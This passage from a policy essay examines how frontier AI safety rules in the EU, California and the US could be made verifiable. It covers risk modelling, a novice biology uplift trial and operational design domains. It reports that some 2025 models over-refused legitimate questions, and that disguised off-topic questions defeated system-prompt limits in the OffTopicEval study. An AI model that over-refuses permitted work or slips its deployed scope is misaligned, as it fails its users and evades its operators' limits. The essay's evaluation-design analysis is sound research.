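The Code defines its vaguer terms. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology. It goes beyond "best practice", which means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time. "State of the art" is easier to apply than "appropriate" because a checker can compare a developer's methods with published ones, whereas "appropriate" has no standard outside the case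 to compare with.

The chapter is much more precise about model theft. Developers must protect their models from outside hackers, whom the glossary describes as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 3 has no such description of the people whose skill the testers must match. Adding one for each scenario would make it much easier to check whether the testers had tried hard enough.

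### Should the wording be tighter?

The main reason for open wording is that the technology changes quickly. When the Code came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three companies have since released much stronger models, and tests chosen for the 2025 models would probably be too easy for the current ones. Open wording also lets developers use better methods as soon as they appear. With a fixed list, developers could prepare their models for the listed tests and neglect everything else.

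The AI Act contains a precise rule that may become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A checker can apply this rule with little dispute. But the chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Many of those models will be far from the most advanced.

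The case against open wording is that it weakens enforcement. A company can't be sure beforehand what will satisfy the AI Office, and the Office can't easily prove that a company did too little. Any dispute would depend on technical judgement, and the company knows its own model far better than the Office does. The chairs recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people, partly because the system depends heavily on expert staff. Open wording also makes it harder to treat companies equally, since two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same margin.

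The Code solves this better in its rules on company management. Measure 8.1 requires "clear responsibilities" for managing risk, which is vague, but it also describes arrangements that meet the requirement. In these, for example, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. A company can organise itself differently if it can defend its choice. The security rules similarly list specific measures, such as 256-bit encryption, and allow alternatives that achieve the same goal. Harmonised standards for other products follow the same pattern.

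Most of the evaluation rules have no equivalent. The AI Office could supply one as guidance, with a method for calculating safety margins and a minimum level of effort in elicitation for each type of risk. The chairs asked the Office to issue guidance on an ongoing basis, so it could update these details much more often than the Code. Developers could still use a different method if they showed that it was better.

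### Choosing which models to examine

The computing threshold determines which models face these duties. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes looking at how models perform instead when deciding which to classify as posing systemic risk. It does not address whether to release them. One outside expert wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

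Vanschoren's "dual trigger" combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily a model gives harmful answers or behaves harmfully. A very capable model may be better behaved than a less capable one that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks. One safety benchmark, AI Luminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time.

To save money, testing would have two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take a fairly cheap set of capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored low and raised no "red flags" would usually be exempt from further testing. The rest, and any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, would go on to more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

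The first stage could miss some of the models that worry Vanschoren most. The study warns that a model with modest general abilities could still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. But the quick tests cover only manipulation and loss of control, so such a model could fall below the capability threshold and never take the weapons or hacking tests. Adding a short test for each of the four risks in the Code would close this gap, at some extra cost.

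The proposal is also not ready to use as a verifiable requirement. It leaves the capability threshold and the definition of a red flag to a group of experts, and suggests updating the tests about every six months. It also doesn't specify whether a model must set off one trigger or both, which determines how a weak model with harmful tendencies is classified.

### Enforcement in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

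Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, and the AI Office has held technical discussions with developers since 2025, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act, so it has to show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

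The Commission does not appear to have revised the Code yet. The chairs suggested reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Signatories discussed the Safety and Security chapter at a meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### California's reliance on companies' own rules

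California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risks from models they use only internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules later.

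New York and Illinois have followed a similar approach with the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper also describes an OpenAI proposal to write these state laws into federal law and then stop states from setting their own rules. The companies' frameworks could then become the basis for national regulation.

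Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. For example, a company that promises to test every model for at least 20 business days but stops after 15 has clearly broken its framework. Another company could stop after five days and probably not break its framework if it had only promised to test "for as long as appropriate."

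SB 53 still has some advantages over the EU's approach. It makes the framework public, so researchers, journalists and competitors can criticise it. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full framework, but the public may see only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. How useful publication is under SB 53 depends on what the framework contains, and Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

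### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling".

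| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting limits and thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for verifiable requirements. A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, but it could not copy good thresholds because nobody has published any. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

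Stelling and colleagues want thresholds set in pairs, one for the danger and one for the protection. In the hacking example, a company might promise that if its model breaks into 30 of the 100 test networks, its safeguards will stop at least 99% of attempts to misuse that ability (these numbers are also invented). If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses development or release. An outside checker could compare both figures with the test results.

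The companies' actual promises are usually looser. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several judge their risk relative to their competitors', so if every company lowered its standards together, none would break its promise. Some have also weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

These scores rate what the companies put in writing, so a company that tests its models thoroughly could score low because it describes the work badly, and one that writes an excellent framework could score high even if it ignores it. The criteria follow an earlier framework proposed by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote this study, so another team might have chosen different criteria or weights. The peer ceiling is also a little optimistic, since no company has tried to carry out all the best commitments at once.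 But the finding that the companies leave their limits undefined doesn't depend on the weights, and readers can check it against the published quotations.

### Washington's secret threshold

The US federal arrangement is formally voluntary. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

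Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar anyone who wasn't a US national, including foreign employees of US companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lawfare reports that the ban was the first time the US had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and at the end of the month it lifted the restrictions on both models.

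OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June too, but only for a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to limit the release. The broad launch had to wait until the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is now voluntary "in name only", since other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is an advocacy group and a strong critic of President Trump, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. But it is hard to call a request fully voluntary when the government has just shown that it can take a competitor's product off the market.

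The more basic problem is that developers can't tell from public documents what they would have to show. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The EU Code also uses the word "appropriate", but it requires developers to write down their reasons and identify what would make those reasons fail.

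The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework but would not say what was in it, according to Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, according to Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller companies are at a particular disadvantage because much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

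Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. But these concerns don't justify hiding how the government chooses trusted partners, and the order classifies only the test.

A secret threshold can still be precise enough that two officials with the right clearance might well agree on whether a model has crossed it. The problem is that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which already handle classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models independently. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

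Independent assessors could catch a mistake in the NSA's testing, but they would have no standard for deciding whether a model can be released. The threshold in the order determines only which models the government may examine. It doesn't specify what a model must do, or what its safeguards must prevent, before the developer can sell it. If the unpublished framework contains such a standard, only the government and the companies it has consulted know what it is.

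## How can one risk be broken down into tests?

A release standard for an AI model has to start from a harm, but evaluators can't test for most harms directly. One of the four risks in the EU's Code is that a model helps people build biological weapons. Much of the worry is about novices, who have no laboratory training and probably couldn't build one without help. Evaluators can't have novices try to build a weapon, so they test parts of the risk separately, such as how much the model helps people with harmless laboratory work, whether its safeguards work, and how quickly staff notice a dangerous conversation.

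Analysts can break a risk down in three main ways. They can follow a path to the harm and estimate the probability of each step. They can look for unsafe actions by the people and software that should prevent the harm. Or they can choose a level of model ability at which certain safeguards become compulsory.

### Probabilities along a path

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building sets out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation gives those steps a likelihood and a severity.

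An event tree starts with a first event and branches at each later step, depending on whether that step happens. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Probabilistic risk assessment assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies the probabilities along each path. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends working in both directions. Working forwards can reveal harms that haven't happened yet, and working backwards keeps the analysis tied to past harms.

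For the novice, a simple path gives this formula:

added attacks per year = people who try × chance of getting the model's help × increase in the chance of completing the work × chance that nobody stops them

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, as in the ISO 21448 formula for unintended braking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people try each year, one in ten gets past the safeguards, the model raises their chance of completing the work from 1% to 3%, and the authorities miss half of those who complete it. The model then adds an average of 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years.

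An analyst can also run the calculation backwards to get a pass mark for a test. If a regulator accepted at most one added attack in 500 years and the other numbers stayed the same, the safeguards would have to stop 99% of people instead of 90%. Testers can check a safeguard against that figure, which is based on a limit on harm rather than on what the developer finds convenient.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer if the analyst ignores how the steps depend on each other. Suppose 90% of the people who try are casual and 10% are determined. The safeguards let through 1% of the casual people and 50% of the determined ones. With the model's help, 0.1% of casual people and 10% of determined people can complete the work. Multiplying the overall averages, 5.9% and 1.1%, gives about 6 successes per 10,000 people. The true figure is about 50, because determined people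 are more likely both to get past the safeguards and to complete the work. Touzet and colleagues report that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

The method's main weakness is that some of its numbers are guesses. If the number of people who try could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, however carefully the developer tests its safeguards.

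### Looking for unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation, rail and defence, needs no probabilities. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or software that should have kept the system safe did the wrong thing or did nothing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

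Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system, which is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition. The model's knowledge of biology would not count as a hazard, but "a novice is getting usable help" would. Reversing that hazard gives the constraint that no novice may get usable help.

In the second stage, analysts draw a diagram of everyone and everything that exercises control, with the instructions they give and the feedback they receive. For a chatbot, the diagram might include the filter that blocks dangerous answers, the reviewers who read alerts, the staff who vet customers, and their managers.

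The third stage takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. The action might be missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or too long. For suspending a user's account, the answers could be:

| Problem | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A reviewer confirms that a conversation is dangerous but leaves the account open | Staff suspend the account in every confirmed case |
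| Wrong | Staff suspend one account while the same person keeps another | A suspension covers all accounts linked to that person |
| Badly timed | Staff act after the user already has the answers | Staff suspend the account within an hour of the alert |
| Too short | The suspension runs out before the investigation ends | Only the investigator can lift a suspension |

Finally, analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. Staff might act late because nobody reads alerts at weekends, or because a reviewer needs a manager's permission to suspend a large customer. Each cause suggests a further requirement, for example that the reviewer on duty can suspend any account without anyone else's approval. An outside checker could test that with an unannounced drill. Analysts also record which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, so that when the developer changes its filter, they can see which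 requirements to recheck.

STPA produces a list of constraints but doesn't quantify them or the harm from violating them. For example, it doesn't show whether the time limit should be an hour or a day, or whether late suspensions do more damage than missing ones.

### STPA and expert workshops

The AI companies' safety frameworks that Mylius examined mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways of finding hazards, but no systematic method. To see what a systematic method would add, Mylius applied STPA to a safety case that other researchers had sketched for a frontier model. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

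The analysis started from a list of hazards, followed one in depth and traced four unsafe actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a faulty software function with no check on whether it had worked. Others were organisational, such as security staff who lacked the authority to enforce a rule when it interfered with important research. An engineer looking for broken parts would probably find the technical causes but could easily miss the organisational ones, which don't involve a broken part.

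Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, but no workshop examined the same case for a direct comparison. The researchers who sketched the safety case never meant it to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The analysis also relied on a published description rather than inside knowledge of a working system.

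The only estimate of how much work this takes comes from a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That was worth the time, but the engineers were looking for causes of service failures, not for dangerous uses of AI. Five months could also be too long for a company that releases a new model every few months, unless it can reuse most of the analysis, as Mylius expects.

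Mylius proposes that an AI company have one or two people apply STPA to a single risk, record how long it takes and compare the results with those of the company's existing methods. This would show whether the extra work reveals anything the company's experts missed.

### Pairing an ability with a safeguard

AI companies mostly use threshold systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual arrangement in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The first threshold is an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company uses a second threshold to judge whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to release or train further.

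To build such a system, the developer chooses a dangerous ability, a test that indicates whether the model has it, the safeguard required if it does, and a test of that safeguard. In biology, novices might attempt a simulation of the work for the first test, some with the model and some without, as the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests. These choices produce an if-then rule, like the paired thresholds in the hacking example. If the model raises the novices' completion rate by 5 percentage points or more, its safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts to get that help.

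This is much easier to apply than a full risk assessment because nobody has to estimate the number of attackers. The drawback is that one or two points on the path have to represent the whole path. The Forum acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after release.

Stelling and colleagues quote one company's threshold, which a model crosses if a malicious non-expert "can" make a pandemic agent with its help. The framework gives no probability, so "can" could mean one novice in two or one in 10,000. The industry's consensus on a core biological threshold is also recent, and the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* still described it as "emerging" in May 2025.

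### Five requirements for the novice risk

The three methods fill each other's gaps. A risk path shows which links need a test and how strict it should be, STPA adds requirements on the staff, and a threshold rule determines when the safeguards become compulsory. Together they could produce these five requirements (the numbers are again invented):

| Link | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Evaluators know, to within 5 percentage points, what share of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for the work without AI | The comparison group in a recent trial |
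| Help from the model | Access to the model raises that share by less than 5 points, and so does every value in the 95% confidence interval | A randomised trial with the model's safeguards off |
| Safeguards | Skilled testers get usable help on at most 1% of dangerous requests, with 95% confidence | Records of the attacks, answers and grades |
| Access | Only researchers whose identity and employer the company has checked can use the model without safeguards | Access records and test applications with false credentials |
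| Monitoring | Staff suspend the account within an hour in at least 95% of planted test cases | Planted conversations and time-stamped records |

If the developer can show that its model meets the second requirement, it doesn't need the last three. Otherwise it needs all of them.

The result of the second requirement depends on the first. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) consulted warned that laboratory work relies on practical know-how that is hard to measure, which makes it harder to set a credible baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers also use different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of five successive models raises novices' scores by 4 points over the previous model, none of them exceeds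 a 5-point limit, but together they add 20 points. Comparing every model with the same baseline without AI avoids this problem.

A comparison group that gets no help from AI is becoming harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home in the evening. If the comparison group gets help from AI, the model under test looks less useful than it is.

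The second requirement needs human participants, but most published measures of AI systems don't use them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics. About 57% assessed the model itself, while only 25% assessed how people interact with its output. The papers concern fairness, privacy and similar principles rather than weapons, but the same difficulty arises with weapons, because a model can give an excellent answer that a novice doesn't understand.

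The last three requirements apply to the system around the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record, so a good test result for them deserves less trust than one for a car's brakes. The access and monitoring requirements fail completely if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can then run the model on their own computer.

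Tests of a model can't measure how many people would try to carry out an attack, even if they cover every answer the model could give, because that number depends on people's intentions. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti, uses historical cases, experts' judgements and the frequency of comparable events to estimate what capability results imply for the risk of attacks. Experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone. A requirement can oblige the developer to record its estimate and sources, but a checker can't verify the estimate with a test.

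### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence for the second requirement comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and attempt five tasks. Together the tasks represented the process of making a virus, but they used harmless materials and did not form a complete project.

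The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. All participants first received four hours of training in using AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

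| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) |

The group with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Neither the main result nor the result for any single task was statistically significant.

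There were some signs that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers planned the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

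The trial was careful in most respects. Only four people in the internet group reported using AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended because it found that the materials supplied made the original mark unrealistic, but it did so before learning who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that make the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

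The participants may not have got the most out of the models. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text can only describe. The trial therefore measures how much the models helped novices, and more practised users might have got more help from them.

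### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

The trial does not show that the models failed to help novices. A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if the model made no difference, and in a small trial even a large effect may not be surprising enough. If three of five people with AI completed a task and none of five without it did, the result would still not be significant at the usual 5% level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory pilot of that size, with five people in each group. Its results favoured the AI group, but the pilot was too small to show whether AI helped.

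If a requirement limits the increase, the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, as with the 2% cap on jailbreak failures. Applied to the main outcome of the novice trial, this gives:

| Required limit on the increase | Upper end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 percentage points | 6.9 points | Inconclusive |
| Less than 10 percentage points | 6.9 points | Pass |
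| Less than double | 2.62 times | Inconclusive |
| Less than triple | 2.62 times | Pass |

Whether the same trial passes therefore depends on the limit, which somebody has to set beforehand. A developer that chose 10 points after seeing the results could claim a pass that means very little. The choice of outcome matters just as much. For growing cells alone, the interval reaches 28.1 points, so the trial would be inconclusive even with a limit of 25 points.

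The trial was too small to support a strict limit because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true completion rate were 6% in both groups, a trial would need about 475 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing that the increase was below 5 percentage points. That is about six times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

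*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect with its confidence interval instead of a yes-or-no verdict on significance. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want reports to state what a trial does and doesn't have the power to show. Both practices would make a weak trial easier to spot.

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, disagree with the whole approach. After trying out a laboratory protocol with volunteers, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense in these studies. They argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer from such a study, and they would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are useful, as the finding about YouTube shows.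 But a company whose safeguards depend on a capability threshold does need a yes or no, and it can collect the descriptions as well, as Hong and colleagues did.

When a test result is inconclusive, a cautious developer acts as if the model had crossed the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies did this in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is sensible because the developer then benefits from running a larger and better trial. If an inconclusive result counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small trial.

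Even a clear pass in this trial would apply only to the models of mid-2025. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The companies have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The paper came out six months after the trial ended, so a developer that waited for a trial like this before each release could have a newer model ready before the results arrived.

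Computer-based tests are much faster than laboratory tests, but they can give very different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a study in which 57 novices answered biology questions on a computer. They were 4.16 times as accurate with models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, as without them. Both findings can be true, because answering a question is easier than keeping cells alive for weeks. But a developer can't assume that a score on a computer-based test predicts the laboratory result. If the next model scores higher on a computer-based test, the safest assumption is that the old laboratory result no longer applies to it.

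### The paths nobody thought of

The five requirements all come from one path, in which a novice asks a chatbot for help. That path leaves out a trained biologist attempting something harder, a group that divides the work, and a person who combines several AI tools. A model could meet all five requirements and still be dangerous in one of these cases.

STPA is more systematic, but it covers only what is in its diagram. If the analysts forget that some customers reach the model through a reseller, they won't ask what happens when the reseller fails to suspend an account. Published lists of AI risks can help analysts notice such gaps, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that they may give a misleading impression of completeness. Databases of past incidents are biased because people tend to report the events that attract attention.

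Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that no safety analysis is complete. Aircraft makers also miss hazards, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. But aviation engineers learn what they overlooked from a long record of accidents and near misses. Building up a similar record of biological attacks would be unacceptable, so a gap in the analysis could stay hidden until the first disaster. Incompleteness is therefore a more serious objection here than for cars or aircraft.

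One response is to favour safeguards that work on many paths at once. Checking who the customers are, protecting the weights from theft and being able to withdraw the model within minutes would help even against paths that nobody foresaw. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand.

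Developers can also estimate how many paths to the harm they have missed. Two teams could list paths separately and compare their lists. If one team finds 20 paths, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's paths. If it has also found about half of all paths, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the teams don't share blind spots, and two groups of AI researchers probably would, so the number of missing paths is likely to be higher. Using police officers or fraud investigators as the second team would make the estimate more believable.

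## Can a model without a fixed use be tested like a product?

Product tests assume an intended use, such as driving on roads, but a general-purpose model might write a children's story, a contract or a payroll program, and some of its users mean harm. Requirements for a whole model have to deal with this range of uses. The five requirements for the novice risk don't, because they cover only one path to one harm.

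Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how evaluation is harder without a fixed task. If software only screens loan applications, evaluators know what it should predict and what data it will receive, and a second team can repeat the measurement. With a general-purpose model, they test broad abilities such as reasoning instead, often with questions that look little like the work people give the model. Lawmakers have a similar problem, because a rule for every use can only rely on what all uses share, such as the amount of computing in training. The resulting rule is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

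Harmful users make it even harder to test a model without a fixed use. Product safety rules cover foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger who distracts the driver, but a car maker doesn't have to show that nobody could drive its car into a crowd. AI developers are expected to consider deliberate attackers, even though no description of intended use will include them.

### The conditions a system is designed for

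Engineers of self-driving cars couldn't test every road in every kind of weather either, so they made the problem manageable by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car can drive itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as originally adopted, the manufacturer sets the limits of this domain. The driving system must detect conditions such as rain, fog, darkness and the type of road, and anticipate when the car is about to leave the domain. At the boundary it must bring the car to a safe stop.

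This greatly narrows what a manufacturer has to prove for approval. The maker of a shuttle for dry days on one industrial estate doesn't have to prove that it can handle snow, as long as it stops when snow falls. The idea is older than the EU's rules. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from the 2018 edition of a standard by SAE, an engineering association. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geography, roads, weather and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

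Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular rules and have no procedure for certifying every kind of "vehicle". Khlaaf argues that AI assessors should similarly carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, rather than wait until a model can be evaluated for every conceivable task.

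Khlaaf's domain has five categories. One of the worked examples is an image classifier for skin cancer:

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use, supply, oversee or are subject to the system | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or race | Race |
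| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data |

The hazard here is that the training images include too few people with darker skin, so the classifier misses their cancers. Assessors rate how severe and how frequent each hazard is and propose ways to reduce it. These measures become safety requirements. Assessors then rate the hazard again and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

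The method is thorough but laborious. For a single application, Khlaaf's eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset make more than 1,000 combinations, even before assessors consider the parts of the system. Most would be irrelevant, but someone has to decide which. Khlaaf also does not specify how to estimate a hazard's likelihood, so the method can produce a requirement without showing how strict it should be.

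*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) calls it "practically impossible" to define such a domain for a general-purpose model. This is compatible with Khlaaf's proposal, because both would assess the application. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) suggests deriving the domain from data when a system is too complex for experts to describe. That could help with an established product, but a new one has no records of use.

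### What would make the limits bind?

A shuttle stops at the edge of its domain. A chatbot may carry on, even if its instructions tell it to discuss only recipes.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well such instructions work. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each specifying a job, what the assistant could do and what it had to refuse. They ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and asked them harmless exam questions unrelated to the job. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions. When another model disguised the questions to look relevant, the failure rate rose to 71%. One of the best models, Mistral 24B, refused 76% of the disguised questions in English, but also refused 27% of legitimate questions.

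These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Extra prompts that pointed the models back to their instructions or to the user's actual question also helped considerably. But a model that usually stays on topic still doesn't have a boundary like the shuttle's. For the limits to bind, the developer has to enforce them outside the model, for example like this:

| Restriction | Illustrative rule for an airline's booking assistant | How to check it |
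|---|---|---|
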